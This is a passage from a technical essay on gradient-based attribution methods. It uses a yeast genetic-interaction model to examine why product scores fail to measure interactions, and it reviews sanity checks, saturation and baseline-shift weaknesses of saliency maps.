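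A network that had learned exactly this no-interaction rule would compute (1 − 0.2*u*)(1 − 0.5*v*), where *u* = *v* = 1 means that both genes are missing. With both missing, the scores are −0.1 and −0.4, and the product score is 0.04. This equals the output of 0.4 times the four-term difference of 0.1, as the rule for one multiplication requires. So the product score works best in a kind of model where geneticists would find no interaction, and it would still be positive for every pair of harmful deletions.

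Conversely, if the double mutant had a fitness of 0.3, the four-term difference would be 0 but ε would be −0.1. That exceeds the screen's intermediate cutoff of 0.08 in magnitude, so the pair would count as a negative interaction if ε were also statistically significant.

The choice of measure changes the result for many real pairs. *A self-consistent probabilistic formulation for inference of interactions* (Fernandez-de-Cossio, Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and Perera-Negrin, 2020) applied both measures to the screen's data on pairs of essential genes, with cutoffs of one standard deviation. The measures disagreed on more than 44% of the pairs that at least one of them reported. They agreed best on the most extreme negative interactions, but the four-term difference found thousands more positive interactions than the other measure. This excess is expected from the algebra, because two harmful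 mutations always add a positive amount to the four-term difference.

There are good reasons to prefer the geneticists' rule for questions about cells. Fuentes Valenzuela and colleagues argue that most pairs of genes should count as non-interacting under a definition of interaction, since most genes have specific and separate functions. Fernandez-de-Cossio and colleagues derive a similar rule from probability theory for effects that either happen or don't. If two causes act through separate pathways, the probability of escaping the effect is the product of the probabilities of escaping it under each cause alone. For example, if one cause kills 20% of cells and another kills 50%, the fraction that survives both is 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%.

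The multiplicative rule is also less sensitive to how fitness is measured. Fuentes Valenzuela and colleagues explain that a colony's expansion rate is proportional to the square root of the cells' growth rate in liquid. Fitnesses of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 on a plate would therefore be 0.64, 0.25 and 0.16 in liquid. The genetic interaction is 0 in both cases, but the four-term difference rises from 0.1 to 0.27.

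The definition of ε limits how negative it can be for very sick strains. If two deletions each leave a fitness of 0.3, the expected fitness of the double mutant is 0.09, so ε cannot fall below −0.09 even if the double mutant dies. *The strength of genetic interactions scales weakly with mutational effects* therefore uses the logarithm of observed over expected fitness, which has no lower limit but needs separate treatment for dead strains.

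Product scores do not account for the choice of scale. Replacing the model's output *f* with its logarithm divides every score on an example by *f* and every product by *f*², so the ranking of products within the example stays the same. But the interaction in the 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 case changes from 0.1 to 0, so the ranking cannot match the interactions on both scales. A researcher using double ablation can get the geneticists' answer by taking the logarithm of each predicted fitness before subtracting.

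### What adding up examples can recover

The rank-one limit applies to a single example. Kronström and colleagues add up products over millions of double deletions, and a sum of rank-one tables can have a higher rank.

Adding up the products over many examples can separate pairs that tie on a single one, as the two-channel function *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ shows. If each input is either 0 (off) or 1 (on), there are 16 combinations, and any two inputs are both on in four of them. When *u*₁ and *v*₁ are both on, each scores 1, so their products add up to 4. When *u*₁ and *v*₂ are both on, *u*₁ scores 1 only if *v*₁ is also on, and *v*₂ scores 1 only if *u*₂ is. Both conditions hold in one combination, so the total is 1.

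To judge such totals, a researcher needs to know what to expect if traits ignored their partners. Suppose that a trait's score does not depend on which trait the other gene has. Then

expected total = number of shared deletions × average score of trait 1 × average score of trait 2

where each average covers all the deletions in which that trait appears. In the 16 combinations, each input has an average score of ½ when it is on, so every pair has an expected total of 4 · ½ · ½ = 1. The mismatched pair has exactly this total, and the matched pair has four times as much. Whatever the totals reveal about interactions is in the departure from this null model.

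The raw totals measure that departure poorly. Two weak traits with average scores of 0.02 and 0.03 that occur together in 10,000 deletions have an expected total of 6. Two stronger traits with averages of 0.1 and 0.2 that occur together in 100 deletions have an expected total of 2. Common traits and individually strong traits therefore rank highest even if no trait affects another.

The number of shared deletions also carries little information about particular pairs, because the screen crossed strains in a grid. For nonessential genes, its supplement describes crossing 3,283 query strains with an array of 3,827 deletion strains. If 100 of the query genes have one trait and 200 of the array genes have another, about 20,000 crosses combine the traits in that direction, so the count is roughly a product of the two traits' frequencies. Under the null model, one number per trait, its frequency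 times its average score, is then nearly enough to produce the whole ranking.

Dividing each total by its expected value, or subtracting the expected value, would remove most of this effect, but the result still would not measure interaction, as the next table shows. The table uses functions of two independent inputs, each on half the time, and gives averages over the cases in which both are on.

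| Function | Average product | Expected product | Departure | Change in *u*'s score when *v* is on | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3*u* + 2*v* | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *uv* | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| *u* + *v* − *uv* | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −1 | −1 |
| *u* + *v* − 2*uv* | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −2 |

The departure is correct for the additive function and has the right sign for the next two, including *u* + *v* − *uv*, a smooth version of "or". Two redundant traits give a total below expectation, though their redundancy isn't visible in a single example. But the departure has the wrong sign for "exclusive or".

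Departures can also arise when neither trait affects the other's score. If a third factor multiplies all the gradients by 1 in half the deletions and by 3 in the rest, the average multiplier is 2, so under the null model the products should increase by a factor of 4. They would actually increase by a factor of 5, the average of 1² and 3², so every pair would exceed its expected total by 25%. Researchers should therefore look for pairs that depart more than comparable pairs do, rather than treat every excess as a sign of interaction.

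The fifth column suggests that comparing the average score of *u* in examples with and without *v* is a better use of the scores than multiplying them. For these functions, the difference between the two averages equals the interaction, because each function is linear in either input when the other is fixed. Deep Feature Interaction Maps are based on the same idea, but they change an input and run the model again instead of comparing existing examples. Comparing existing examples takes no extra passes through the network. However, genes with a given trait also differ from other genes in many other ways, and any of those differences could change the score, a problem that the maps avoid.

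### Signs

Multiplication also loses the sign of each score. Two traits with scores of −0.3 and −0.2 have a product of 0.06, the same as two traits with scores of 0.3 and 0.2. If one trait raises predicted fitness and the other lowers it, their product is negative, so the pair falls near the bottom of a ranking by signed totals, however strongly the two interact.

The product and the interaction can also differ in sign. In *u*₁*v*₁ − *u*₂*v*₂ with all inputs equal to 1, *u*₂ and *v*₂ each have a score of −1, so the product of their scores is 1, but their interaction is −1. The scores of *u*₁ and *v*₂ have a product of −1 even though the two inputs don't interact.

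This matters for yeast because geneticists treat the two directions differently. A negative interaction means that the double mutant is sicker than expected, and a positive one means that it is healthier. *TheCellMap.org* reports about 550,000 negative interactions and 350,000 positive ones in the screen data, and describes the negative ones as particularly interesting because they tend to connect genes with related functions. A high positive product score does not indicate whether to expect a negative or a positive interaction.

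Products of opposite sign can cancel when they are added, just as single scores can. The yeast procedure adds signed products, so it would miss a pair whose products were positive in half its deletions and equally negative in the rest. Adding absolute products would prevent the cancellation, but it would increase the advantage of common traits, because each additional deletion could raise the total but never lower it.

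### The repeated traits in the yeast top ten

Eight of the ten highest-ranked yeast pairs contain inositol use or bleomycin resistance. Inositol use appears in four, bleomycin resistance in five, and the top pair contains both. A ranking driven by single scores would look like this, with a few high-scoring traits paired repeatedly with different partners.

One strength per trait is enough to reproduce all ten published totals exactly. If inositol use has strength 1, bleomycin resistance must have strength 0.003471 to match the top pair, decreased glutamate use must have strength 0.002002 / 0.003471, or about 0.577, to match the second, and so on. No contradiction arises because the pairs, drawn as links between traits, form no closed loop. Any ten positive totals for pairs arranged this way would fit equally well, so the exact fit is no evidence that single strengths produced the list.

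A test needs four totals that form a loop. The earlier comparison of inositol use with decreased glutamate use relied on such a loop. One of its totals, for inositol use with salt-related cell morphology, was missing from the top ten, which ruled out a single fixed strength for each trait. This did not establish an interaction, because the null model would explain the gap if that pair occurred together about half as often as the other three counts would suggest.

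The repetition could also reflect biology. Genetic networks have hubs, genes that interact with many others, and *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* reports that essential genes are densely connected. In *Conserved rules govern genetic interaction degree across species*, Koch, Costanzo and colleagues (2012) studied 3,456 nonessential yeast genes and found that genes whose deletion harmed growth more tended to have a larger number of negative interactions (a correlation of 0.75). In a distantly related yeast, *Schizosaccharomyces pombe*, the correlation was 0.48. If traits behave like genes in this respect, choosing pairs in which both traits have strong single scores would find more interactions than choosing pairs at random.

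Deletions with larger single effects tend to have larger interactions, which is probably the best biological argument for product scores, but the product grows much faster than the interaction. *The strength of genetic interactions scales weakly with mutational effects* analysed about 5.4 million double mutants and measured both single effects and interactions on a logarithmic scale. Doubling both single effects increased the typical size of the interaction by a factor of only √2 (about 1.4), whereas it would quadruple their product. The typical interaction was 0.076 for two deletions that each reduce growth to 0.95, and 0.241 for two that each reduce it to 0.60. On the logarithmic scale, the single effects are about 10 times as large in the second case and their product is about 100 times as large, but the typical interaction is only about 3 times as large.

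The average interaction was also close to zero at every size of effect. Strong single effects therefore make a large positive or negative interaction more likely, but they don't indicate which partners will produce it. Koch and colleagues found that other properties of a gene still helped predict its number of interactions after accounting for the harm done by deleting it, so real hubs are more than genes with strong single effects.

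The ten rows don't show whether a trait is a hub or just strong or common. It would help to publish the number of deletions each pair occurs in and the average score of each trait in the pair. If inositol use and bleomycin resistance had totals close to the null model's with most partners, they would be prominent because of their frequency and single scores. Totals well above the null model's with many partners would be consistent with hubs in the graph model, and double ablation could then test whether those pairs interact.

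## Do the scores depend on what the model has learned?

If the yeast ranking reflects what the network learned about growth, it should change when that learning is removed. A researcher can test this by replacing every weight in the network with a random number, so that it no longer predicts growth, and ranking the trait pairs again. If inositol use and salt resistance still rank near the top, the learned weights cannot explain their position.

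Adebayo and colleagues developed two tests of this kind for image classifiers and called them sanity checks. One randomizes the network's weights, and the other randomizes the training labels.

### Randomizing weights and labels

In the cascading form of the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues reset the layer nearest the output, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the input, recomputing the scores at every stage. In the independent form, they reset one layer at a time and left the others as trained. They drew the new weights from a narrow normal distribution around zero, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

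For the label test, they shuffled the labels among the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Such a network has memorized its examples and does no better than chance on new images. They then compared its scores on test images with those from a network trained on the correct labels.

For photographs, they used Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, and reset it in 17 stages. They also used two smaller networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the clothing pictures of Fashion MNIST.

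They measured similarity mainly by Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They computed it for both the signed scores and their absolute values. For the photographs, they added two measures of visual similarity, one based on local patterns of brightness and contrast and the other on the directions of edges.

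Plain gradients passed both tests because they changed a great deal. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through each ReLU, barely changed when the weights were random, so Adebayo and colleagues count it as a failure. In one example, where the task was to estimate a child's age from a skeletal X-ray, its maps from a trained network and a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable.

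For gradient × input, the result depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. The outline of a bird remained visible in the maps after several stages of randomization, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. When the signs were kept, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Integrated gradients behaved the same way. In the label test, the signs of both methods' scores changed, but the shape of the digit remained. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

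### Why the input shows through

Randomizing a model's weights changes the gradient in a gradient × input score but not the input. To isolate the input's effect, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied the same image separately by two unrelated sets of random numbers instead of gradients from a network. The structure of the image dominated both products.

Here is a small example with four inputs:

| Input | Trained gradient | Trained score | Random gradient | Random score |
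|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 5 | −0.4 | −2 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Ranking the inputs by absolute score gives the same order both times, so the rank correlation is 1. It is only 0.2 when the scores keep their signs.

How strongly the input dominates depends on how much its values vary. The logarithm of an absolute score is the logarithm of the input's size plus the logarithm of the gradient's size. If two networks have unrelated gradients, the correlation between their log scores over the nonzero inputs is

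variance of log inputs / (variance of log inputs + variance of log gradients)

If the two variances are equal, the correlation is 0.5, even though the networks have nothing in common. If every nonzero input is 1, the inputs' logarithms do not vary, so the correlation is 0.

In addition, an input of zero scores zero whatever the model's weights are. This matters most for sparse data such as MNIST, where most of each image is black background.

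This doesn't make gradient × input wrong, because a contribution should depend on the size of the input, as it did in the earlier example of the two investments. The mistake is to treat the shape of a map as something the network learned when the input already has that shape.

### Signs and shared zeros

The dispute over these tests began before the full set of experiments appeared. In the workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that random and trained networks produced similar explanations. They conjectured that the scores are dominated by low-level features, which are largely determined by the network's architecture.

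Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, a reply to that paper, explained the results on integrated gradients differently. The workshop paper had taken absolute values before comparing scores, and it had included the black pixels, which make up about 80% of a typical MNIST image. With a black baseline, integrated gradients must give every black pixel a score of zero, so the scores for any two networks match on most of the image.

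The size of this effect is easy to work out. Suppose a share *z* of the inputs scores zero in both networks and the remaining absolute scores are unrelated. For a large number of inputs, the rank correlation is

3*z* / (1 + *z* + *z*²)

At *z* = 0.5 this gives 0.86, and at *z* = 0.8 it gives 0.98. Sundararajan and Taly found similar values when they compared random vectors. Signed scores mostly avoid the problem because zeros then rank between the positive and negative scores.

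When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between absolute scores dropped sharply after they randomized the output layer, then levelled off at about 0.4. To explain this plateau, they multiplied MNIST images by pairs of random vectors, as in the fixed-input experiment. The average correlation between the products was 0.424, so the input alone would produce the plateau. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0.0.

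That 0.424 is a better reference point than the one in the full study, where Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient × input maps with pure noise and found correlations of about 0.001. Their result shows that the measure stays near zero when maps are unrelated. But noise contains no trace of the image, whereas gradient × input on a randomized network still multiplies the gradient by the image. The absolute scores from that network can therefore correlate at 0.4 with the trained network's scores without any influence from the learned weights.

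The full study reported correlations both with and without signs, and the two groups' numbers agree, but they interpret them differently. Sundararajan and Taly argue that scores should keep their signs and that a good picture would show positive and negative scores separately. Adebayo and colleagues were concerned with how people read the pictures, and a reader who sees the outline of a bird may not notice that the scores of half its pixels have changed sign. Sundararajan and Taly claimed only that this evidence does not show the methods to be untrustworthy.

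### Two repairs

If multiplying by the input causes the similarity, one remedy is to leave that step out. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, compared integrated gradients with and without this multiplication. They randomized an Inception network from the top down, with ten random draws per layer. Without the multiplication, the maps looked random from the third layer onwards, and their structural similarity to the original maps was about half as high as with it.

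The results for text were different. Kokhlikyan and colleagues trained the language model BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative and scored each word by summing over the dimensions of its embedding. When they randomized the weights, both versions changed completely, with median similarities near zero. They suggest that embedding dimensions have no visible pattern comparable to the shapes in a picture, and that positive and negative terms cancel in the sum.

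The cancellation is incomplete. If the gradients are random, the sum for a word averages zero, but its typical size is proportional to the length of the word's embedding vector, so words with long vectors still tend to have large absolute scores. The same applies to knowledge graph nodes if a user sums gradient × input over each node's embedding.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend computing explanations with and without the input multiplier to see how much it affects them. Without the multiplier, the scores would measure sensitivity rather than contribution.

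Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, kept the multiplication by the input but filtered the scores by comparing them across classes. Their method computes gradient × input for every class. A pixel keeps a positive score for the chosen class only if no other class has a higher score at that pixel, and a negative score only if no other class has a lower one. All other pixels get zero.

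The rule removes features that support many classes at once, such as the general outline of an object. It also removes almost everything when the gradients are random. With *k* classes and independent, symmetric random gradients, the chance that a nonzero pixel survives is

(2/*k*) · (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)

Gupta and Arora give 1/*k*, but they overlook that a pixel can survive by being either the highest or the lowest. The difference is unimportant for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, since both formulas predict a nearly blank map.

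Their experiments support this. On VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, the filtered map went almost blank whichever layer they randomized, while the ordinary gradient × input map still showed the bird. They also trained a network on MNIST with shuffled labels to more than 98% accuracy. That network's ordinary map of a handwritten 3 still showed the digit, but its filtered map did not. The evidence consists of example images rather than similarity scores over many inputs.

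The filter removes scores from a random network because random gradients rarely give the same output the winning score. It therefore passes the test by design, which doesn't show that the pixels left in a trained network's map are the right ones. The filter also cannot help with the yeast model, which has a single output. With *k* = 1, the formula gives a survival rate of 1, so every score stays.

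### How much a pass or a failure means

A method can fail a sanity check on one dataset and pass it on another. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains nothing except the digit. A good saliency map for a trained network should therefore highlight the digit, but the map for a random network may highlight it for the same reason. The two maps can then be alike even if the method has no fault.

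They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to use only part of the image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the incomplete images. In another, they added shapes to the digits and trained one network to identify the digit and a second to identify the shape. They also placed pairs of ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with only one picture determining the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and its maps highlighted the correct object.

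These results disprove the general claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model. On data resembling MNIST, however, its maps would still be nearly the same with or without training. Yona and Greenfeld tested only guided backpropagation and plain gradients, so their results don't show how gradient × input would behave on the redesigned tasks. The two researchers conclude that passing the tests may be too weak a requirement to separate good methods from bad ones.

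Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the tests can rank a worse method above a better one. Using 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies and recorded how far the prediction fell. The regions picked by guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation mattered more to the prediction than those picked by plain gradients, gradient × input or integrated gradients. Yet guided backpropagation did worse than all three gradient methods in the weight test.

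Noise explains part of the contradiction. Binder and colleagues prove that structural similarity, one of the measures in these tests, is close to its minimum when two maps are statistically unrelated. A method that ignored the network and returned random numbers would therefore score very well. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so they have an advantage unrelated to the quality of the explanation.

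The rest of the explanation is that cascading randomization leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no change to the upper layers can make the output respond to it, so a faithful method should give the grass a score near zero both before and after randomization. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's values past the next few layers. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such a network, its outputs for the different classes remained strongly correlated with the originals.

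Regions with strong activations also tend to keep large scores, because large activations tend to stay influential. Suppose two equally numerous groups of activations feed into a unit, and every activation in the stronger group is at least ten times as large as any in the weaker one. By their theorem, if random weights make the stronger group's contribution positive, the weaker group's contribution matches or exceeds it only about 3% of the time.

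Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should change when the model does. They advise using the test only to decide whether randomization has an effect, keeping the scores' signs, and not ranking methods by how much their scores change. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) similarly presents the weight test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet.

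Evaluations of new methods do not always include a randomization test. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, compared their own attribution methods with established ones on faithfulness, localization and robustness, but their main results on VGG-16 have no randomization score. Guided backpropagation was among the stronger established methods, with 0.632 on one measure of how well scores fall on the labelled object, compared with 0.554 for integrated gradients. Other tests do not fully replace randomization. On selectivity, where lower is better, a random map scored 3.570, better than integrated gradients at 4.838.

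### What stays fixed in a list of pairs

A list of trait pairs also contains structure that comes from the input, like the bird's outline. Randomizing the weights does not change which traits a gene has or which genes the screen deleted together, so two traits that occur together in 10,000 deletions will still do so after the weights are randomized.

Link scores avoid one problem with images, since every link has a weight of 1 and the multiplier cannot make one existing link score higher than another. The multiplier only reflects which links exist, but this still affects a pair's total, because the yeast procedure adds up one product for each deletion in which the pair occurs.

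Suppose a random network gives every link a score of about 0.1 in size, so that each product is about 0.01 in size. If each trait's scores keep the same sign across deletions, a pair with 10,000 shared deletions totals about ±100, and a pair with 100 totals about ±1. If the signs of the products vary at random from one deletion to the next, the totals are typically about 1 and 0.1 in size. The more common pair has the larger absolute total in both cases. This is the count-times-averages null model again, with averages set by random weights.

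Keeping signs helps less with products than with single scores. Suppose the yeast model has no biases and each gene's traits account for its whole vector. Doubling all of one gene's inputs then doubles the output *f*, so the scores of that gene's traits add up to *f*, and so do the other gene's. The products over all cross-gene pairs therefore add up to *f* × *f*, which is positive whatever the weights are.

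To estimate this effect roughly, suppose each gene has 50 traits whose scores have random signs and a typical size of *s*. Then *f* is typically about √50 · *s*, and *f*² is about 50*s*². Dividing *f*² by the 2,500 pairs gives an average product of about 0.02*s*². The table compares this small positive average with the random variation in a pair's total, assuming signs vary independently between deletions.

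| Shared deletions | Total from the positive average | Typical random variation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2*s*² | 10*s*² |
| 10,000 | 200*s*² | 100*s*² |

For the common pair, the positive average is larger than the random variation, so an untrained network of this kind would tend to rank common pairs near the top even with every sign kept.

The architecture can also favour certain traits. Adebayo and colleagues illustrated this for images with a network that has one small random filter. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. That pattern changes at the edges of objects, so the gradient map shows edges without any training.

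In the yeast network, the corresponding feature is the maximum over neighbours, taken separately for each type of link. If a gene has only one link of some type, that link supplies the maximum in every dimension and receives all the gradient that reaches it. If the gene has 20, each link supplies the maximum in a twentieth of the dimensions on average. A trait that is usually a gene's only neighbour through its type of link therefore has an advantage whatever the weights. Inositol use might be such a trait, but the published ranking does not include the counts needed to check.

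### Testing the yeast ranking

Kronström and colleagues do not describe a randomization test in their account of the ranking or its results. Such a test would also help interpret their observation that phenotypes dominate the network's importance scores, which they cite as further support for their expectation that phenotypes would be the most informative part of the graph. If phenotypes also dominated the scores of an untrained network, perhaps because genes have so many phenotype links, their dominance would not be evidence of what the trained network had learned.

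The test would need three kinds of comparison model:

1. Several networks trained on the real data from different random starting weights. These show how much the list varies between models that have learned the same task.
2. Several networks with random weights in every layer. Resetting only the final network would leave the learned gene vectors in place, which is the weakness that Binder and colleagues found in top-down tests.
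3. Several networks trained on shuffled fitness values.

The starting box embeddings come from the class hierarchies rather than the growth data, so whether to reset them is a separate decision. Resetting everything except the boxes would test what the growth data added. Resetting the boxes as well would test whether the list depends on anything learned.

Shuffling has a different effect here than on MNIST. The yeast network probably cannot memorize ten million shuffled fitness values, so it would learn to predict nearly the same growth for every pair of genes. Its scores would then be very small, and the product of two scores would shrink even more, to a hundredth if each score shrank to a tenth. But ranks don't depend on size, so the list could look the same as before. The researcher should therefore compare the size of the totals as well as their order.

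A more selective shuffle would test the claim about interactions. A researcher could keep each pair's product of single-mutant fitnesses, shuffle the departures from that product (ε) among the gene pairs, and retrain the model. The new data would contain the same single-gene effects, but the interactions would be randomly assigned to gene pairs. If the ranking stayed the same, it would not have come from the real interactions.

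To compare two lists, the researcher would compute the rank correlation of their signed totals, leaving out pairs of traits that never occur together, because those pairs total zero under any weights. If such pairs made up half of all possible pairs and were included, two otherwise unrelated lists of absolute totals would have a rank correlation of 0.86, by the formula for shared zeros.

A correlation over the whole list can miss overlap at the top, which is the only part biologists look at. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 pairs are so common that they always have the largest absolute totals, and that 50 of them are positive in the trained network and so form the top of its list. In a random network, each common pair has an even chance of being positive, so about 25 of the original 50 would be in the top 50 again, even though the signed correlation over all 10,000 pairs could be close to zero.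 Two randomly chosen sets of 50 pairs would share only 0.25 pairs on average.

The comparison should therefore include the overlap among the top 100 pairs, both before and after the nutrient filter. The filter does not depend on the weights, so even a random network's filtered list contains only pairs that involve a nutrient, and it could look quite sensible to a biologist. Comparing the lists again after dividing each total by the one expected under the null model would show how much of the agreement comes from the frequency and average strength of the traits.

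The test can be run on a random sample of the screen. With 100,000 deletions, 20 random networks would take two million forward and backward passes, a fifth of the computation behind the original list. Retraining would take more computation, but a few shuffled models would be enough to reveal a large effect.

Suppose lists from separately trained networks correlate at 0.8 with one another. If they also correlate at 0.7 with lists from random networks, most of the agreement comes from the graph, the screen and the architecture, whereas a correlation of only 0.1 would mean that most of it comes from training.

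The researcher could also check how a single pair ranks across random networks. If inositol use and salt resistance ranked in the top ten for 15 of 20 such networks, their position in the published list would be weak evidence of what the model had learned. The laboratory result would still hold, but the database's coverage of those traits would better explain why the pair was tested.

A list that changed completely would pass the test, but that would be weak evidence for a claim about interactions. For 3*u* + 2*v*, the scores at *u* = *v* = 1 are the weights, 3 and 2. New weights would change the scores and their product, even though the two inputs do not interact under any weights.

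## Do the scores match what the model computes?

Scores that change with a model's training can still be wrong about how its inputs affect its output. Gradient × input estimates how much the output changes as an input goes from zero to its current value, assuming the slope at the current value holds throughout. The slope may differ elsewhere in that range, and zero may be an arbitrary baseline.

### Flat stretches and thresholds

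In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues illustrated saturation with a small network. The numbers they give fit the function

*f* = 0.1 + 0.2 · ReLU(*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + 2)

At the reference input (0, 0), the ReLU outputs 2 and *f* is 0.5. At *x*₁ = *x*₂ = −1, the ReLU is off and *f* is 0.1. Together the inputs lower the output by 0.4. But a small change to either input leaves the ReLU off, so both gradients are zero and gradient × input scores both inputs zero.

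DeepLIFT compares the ReLU's activation of 0 with its reference activation of 2. It divides the 0.4 drop in output in proportion to what each input contributed, which gives −0.133 to *x*₁ and −0.267 to *x*₂. Integrated gradients gives the same scores, because the ReLU is on for the first two-thirds of the path from (0, 0). Both methods fix the false zeros, but multiplying their scores doesn't give the interaction. The four-term difference is 0.1 − 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.2, but the product of the two scores is 0.036.

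In the same paper's DNA task, the network had to pick out sequences containing both GATA and CAGATG rather than just one of them. Gradient × input missed GATA. The trained network had an AUROC of 0.907 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). If half of the negative sequences contained CAGATG, a network that detected only that pattern would reach 0.75, so this one was almost certainly using GATA as well. Yet in the sequence the paper displays, a product score would have been close to zero for GATA and CAGATG, the pair the task was designed around.

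Saturation is widespread in at least one large image classifier. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) raised the brightness of 30 photographs from zero to normal while recording GoogLeNet's score for the top class. For most of the photographs, the score had levelled off by 20% of normal brightness. In a photograph of a camera, most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas raised the score from 0.9938 to 0.9966. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that gradients shrink once a network has learned a feature well. If so, a better model would not have more informative gradients.

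The opposite error occurs just above a threshold. In their 2017 DeepLIFT paper, Shrikumar and colleagues consider the unit ReLU(*x* − 10). At *x* = 10.1 the output is 0.1, but gradient × input gives *x* a score of 10.1 and assigns −10 to the bias. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients give *x* the correct 0.1. If a model adds two such units, one for each of two inputs at 10.1, the product score is about 102, although the inputs do not interact and the whole output is 0.2. In a simulated DNA task, this kind of jump in the score at a threshold led gradient × input to give high scores to weak, accidental matches to a binding pattern.

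Bottlenecks such as min(*u*, *v*) remain a problem for integrated gradients. All along the path from zero, only the smaller input has a nonzero gradient, so it gets the whole score and the product of the two scores is zero. Shrikumar and colleagues added a rule to DeepLIFT, RevealCancel, that treats positive and negative contributions separately and gives each input half of the minimum. They tested it on simulated sequences containing the GATA1 and TAL1 patterns, with a network trained to detect when both were present. Gradient × input, integrated gradients and the simpler form of DeepLIFT sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a score of zero or less, but DeepLIFT with RevealCancel never did.

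These failures do not affect every model. Shrikumar and colleagues used attribution scores to choose which pixels to erase to make one handwritten digit look like another. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient × input, which suggests that saturation and thresholds matter little there. A researcher can compare the two methods on a sample of yeast deletions before deciding whether gradient × input, which takes less computation, is good enough.

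### Moving the zero point

Two networks can compute the same function and still get different gradient × input scores if their inputs are measured from different zero points. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added a constant *m* to every input. Each first-layer unit computes *w* · *x* + *b*, so they cancelled the shift by subtracting *w* · *m* from the bias *b*. All later activations, the output and the gradient stay the same, but the score changes from *x* times the gradient to (*x* + *m*) times the gradient.

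Kindermans and colleagues took a network that classifies handwritten digits and shifted its pixel values from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0. The black background is 0 in the original coding, so it gets a score of zero. After the shift, the white strokes of the digit are 0 and get a score of zero, while the background can get a nonzero score. They also chose a different shift for each pixel so that a hand-drawn cat would appear in the score map for a digit.

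Plain gradients pass this test, and integrated gradients passes it if the baseline moves with the data, because only the difference between the input and the baseline enters the formula. Kindermans and colleagues used the lowest pixel value in the dataset as the baseline. That worked for a uniform shift but failed when they added a checkerboard, because a uniform baseline no longer matched the shifted black image. The weakness of gradient × input is therefore that its baseline stays at zero even when the data shift.

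Shifting an input's scale can enlarge the product score or reverse its sign without changing the interaction. For example, the function 3*u* + 2*v* has no interaction between *u* and *v*, but its product score at *u* = *v* = 1 is 6. The score becomes 12 if the researcher records *u* on a scale that reads one unit higher, and −6 if the scale reads two units lower.

The usual coding for links in a graph is easy to defend, because 1 means that the message passes and 0 means that it does not. Coding these states as 0 and −1 instead would give every existing link a score of zero. The position of a box in the yeast model's embedding space has no such natural zero, so shifts matter more for node scores than for link scores.

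### Changing every class score at once

A classifier's logit gradients can also change without affecting its predictions. The softmax depends only on the differences between the raw class scores, or logits, so adding the same function *g*(*x*) to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds the gradient of *g* to each logit's gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that logit gradients can take any form without affecting the classifier's predictions.

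Suppose class A has logit *u* and class B has logit *v*, with both inputs at 1. For A's logit, *u* scores 1 and *v* scores 0, so their product is 0. Adding 10*u* + 10*v* to both logits changes the scores to 11 and 10 and the product to 110, but leaves the class probabilities unchanged. *u* and *v* do not interact in either version of the logit.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on VGG19, an image classifier. Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the feature maps of a late layer, was supposed to locate a football in a picture. After an alteration that did not affect the probabilities, the map computed from logits highlighted the upper left corner of the picture, while the map computed from probabilities did not change.

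Subtracting the average logit across classes, which Shrikumar and colleagues recommended for other reasons, removes *g* completely. Explaining the probability instead of the logit also solves the problem, but it again weights confident and uncertain examples unequally. The yeast model has one output and no softmax, so it does not have this problem.

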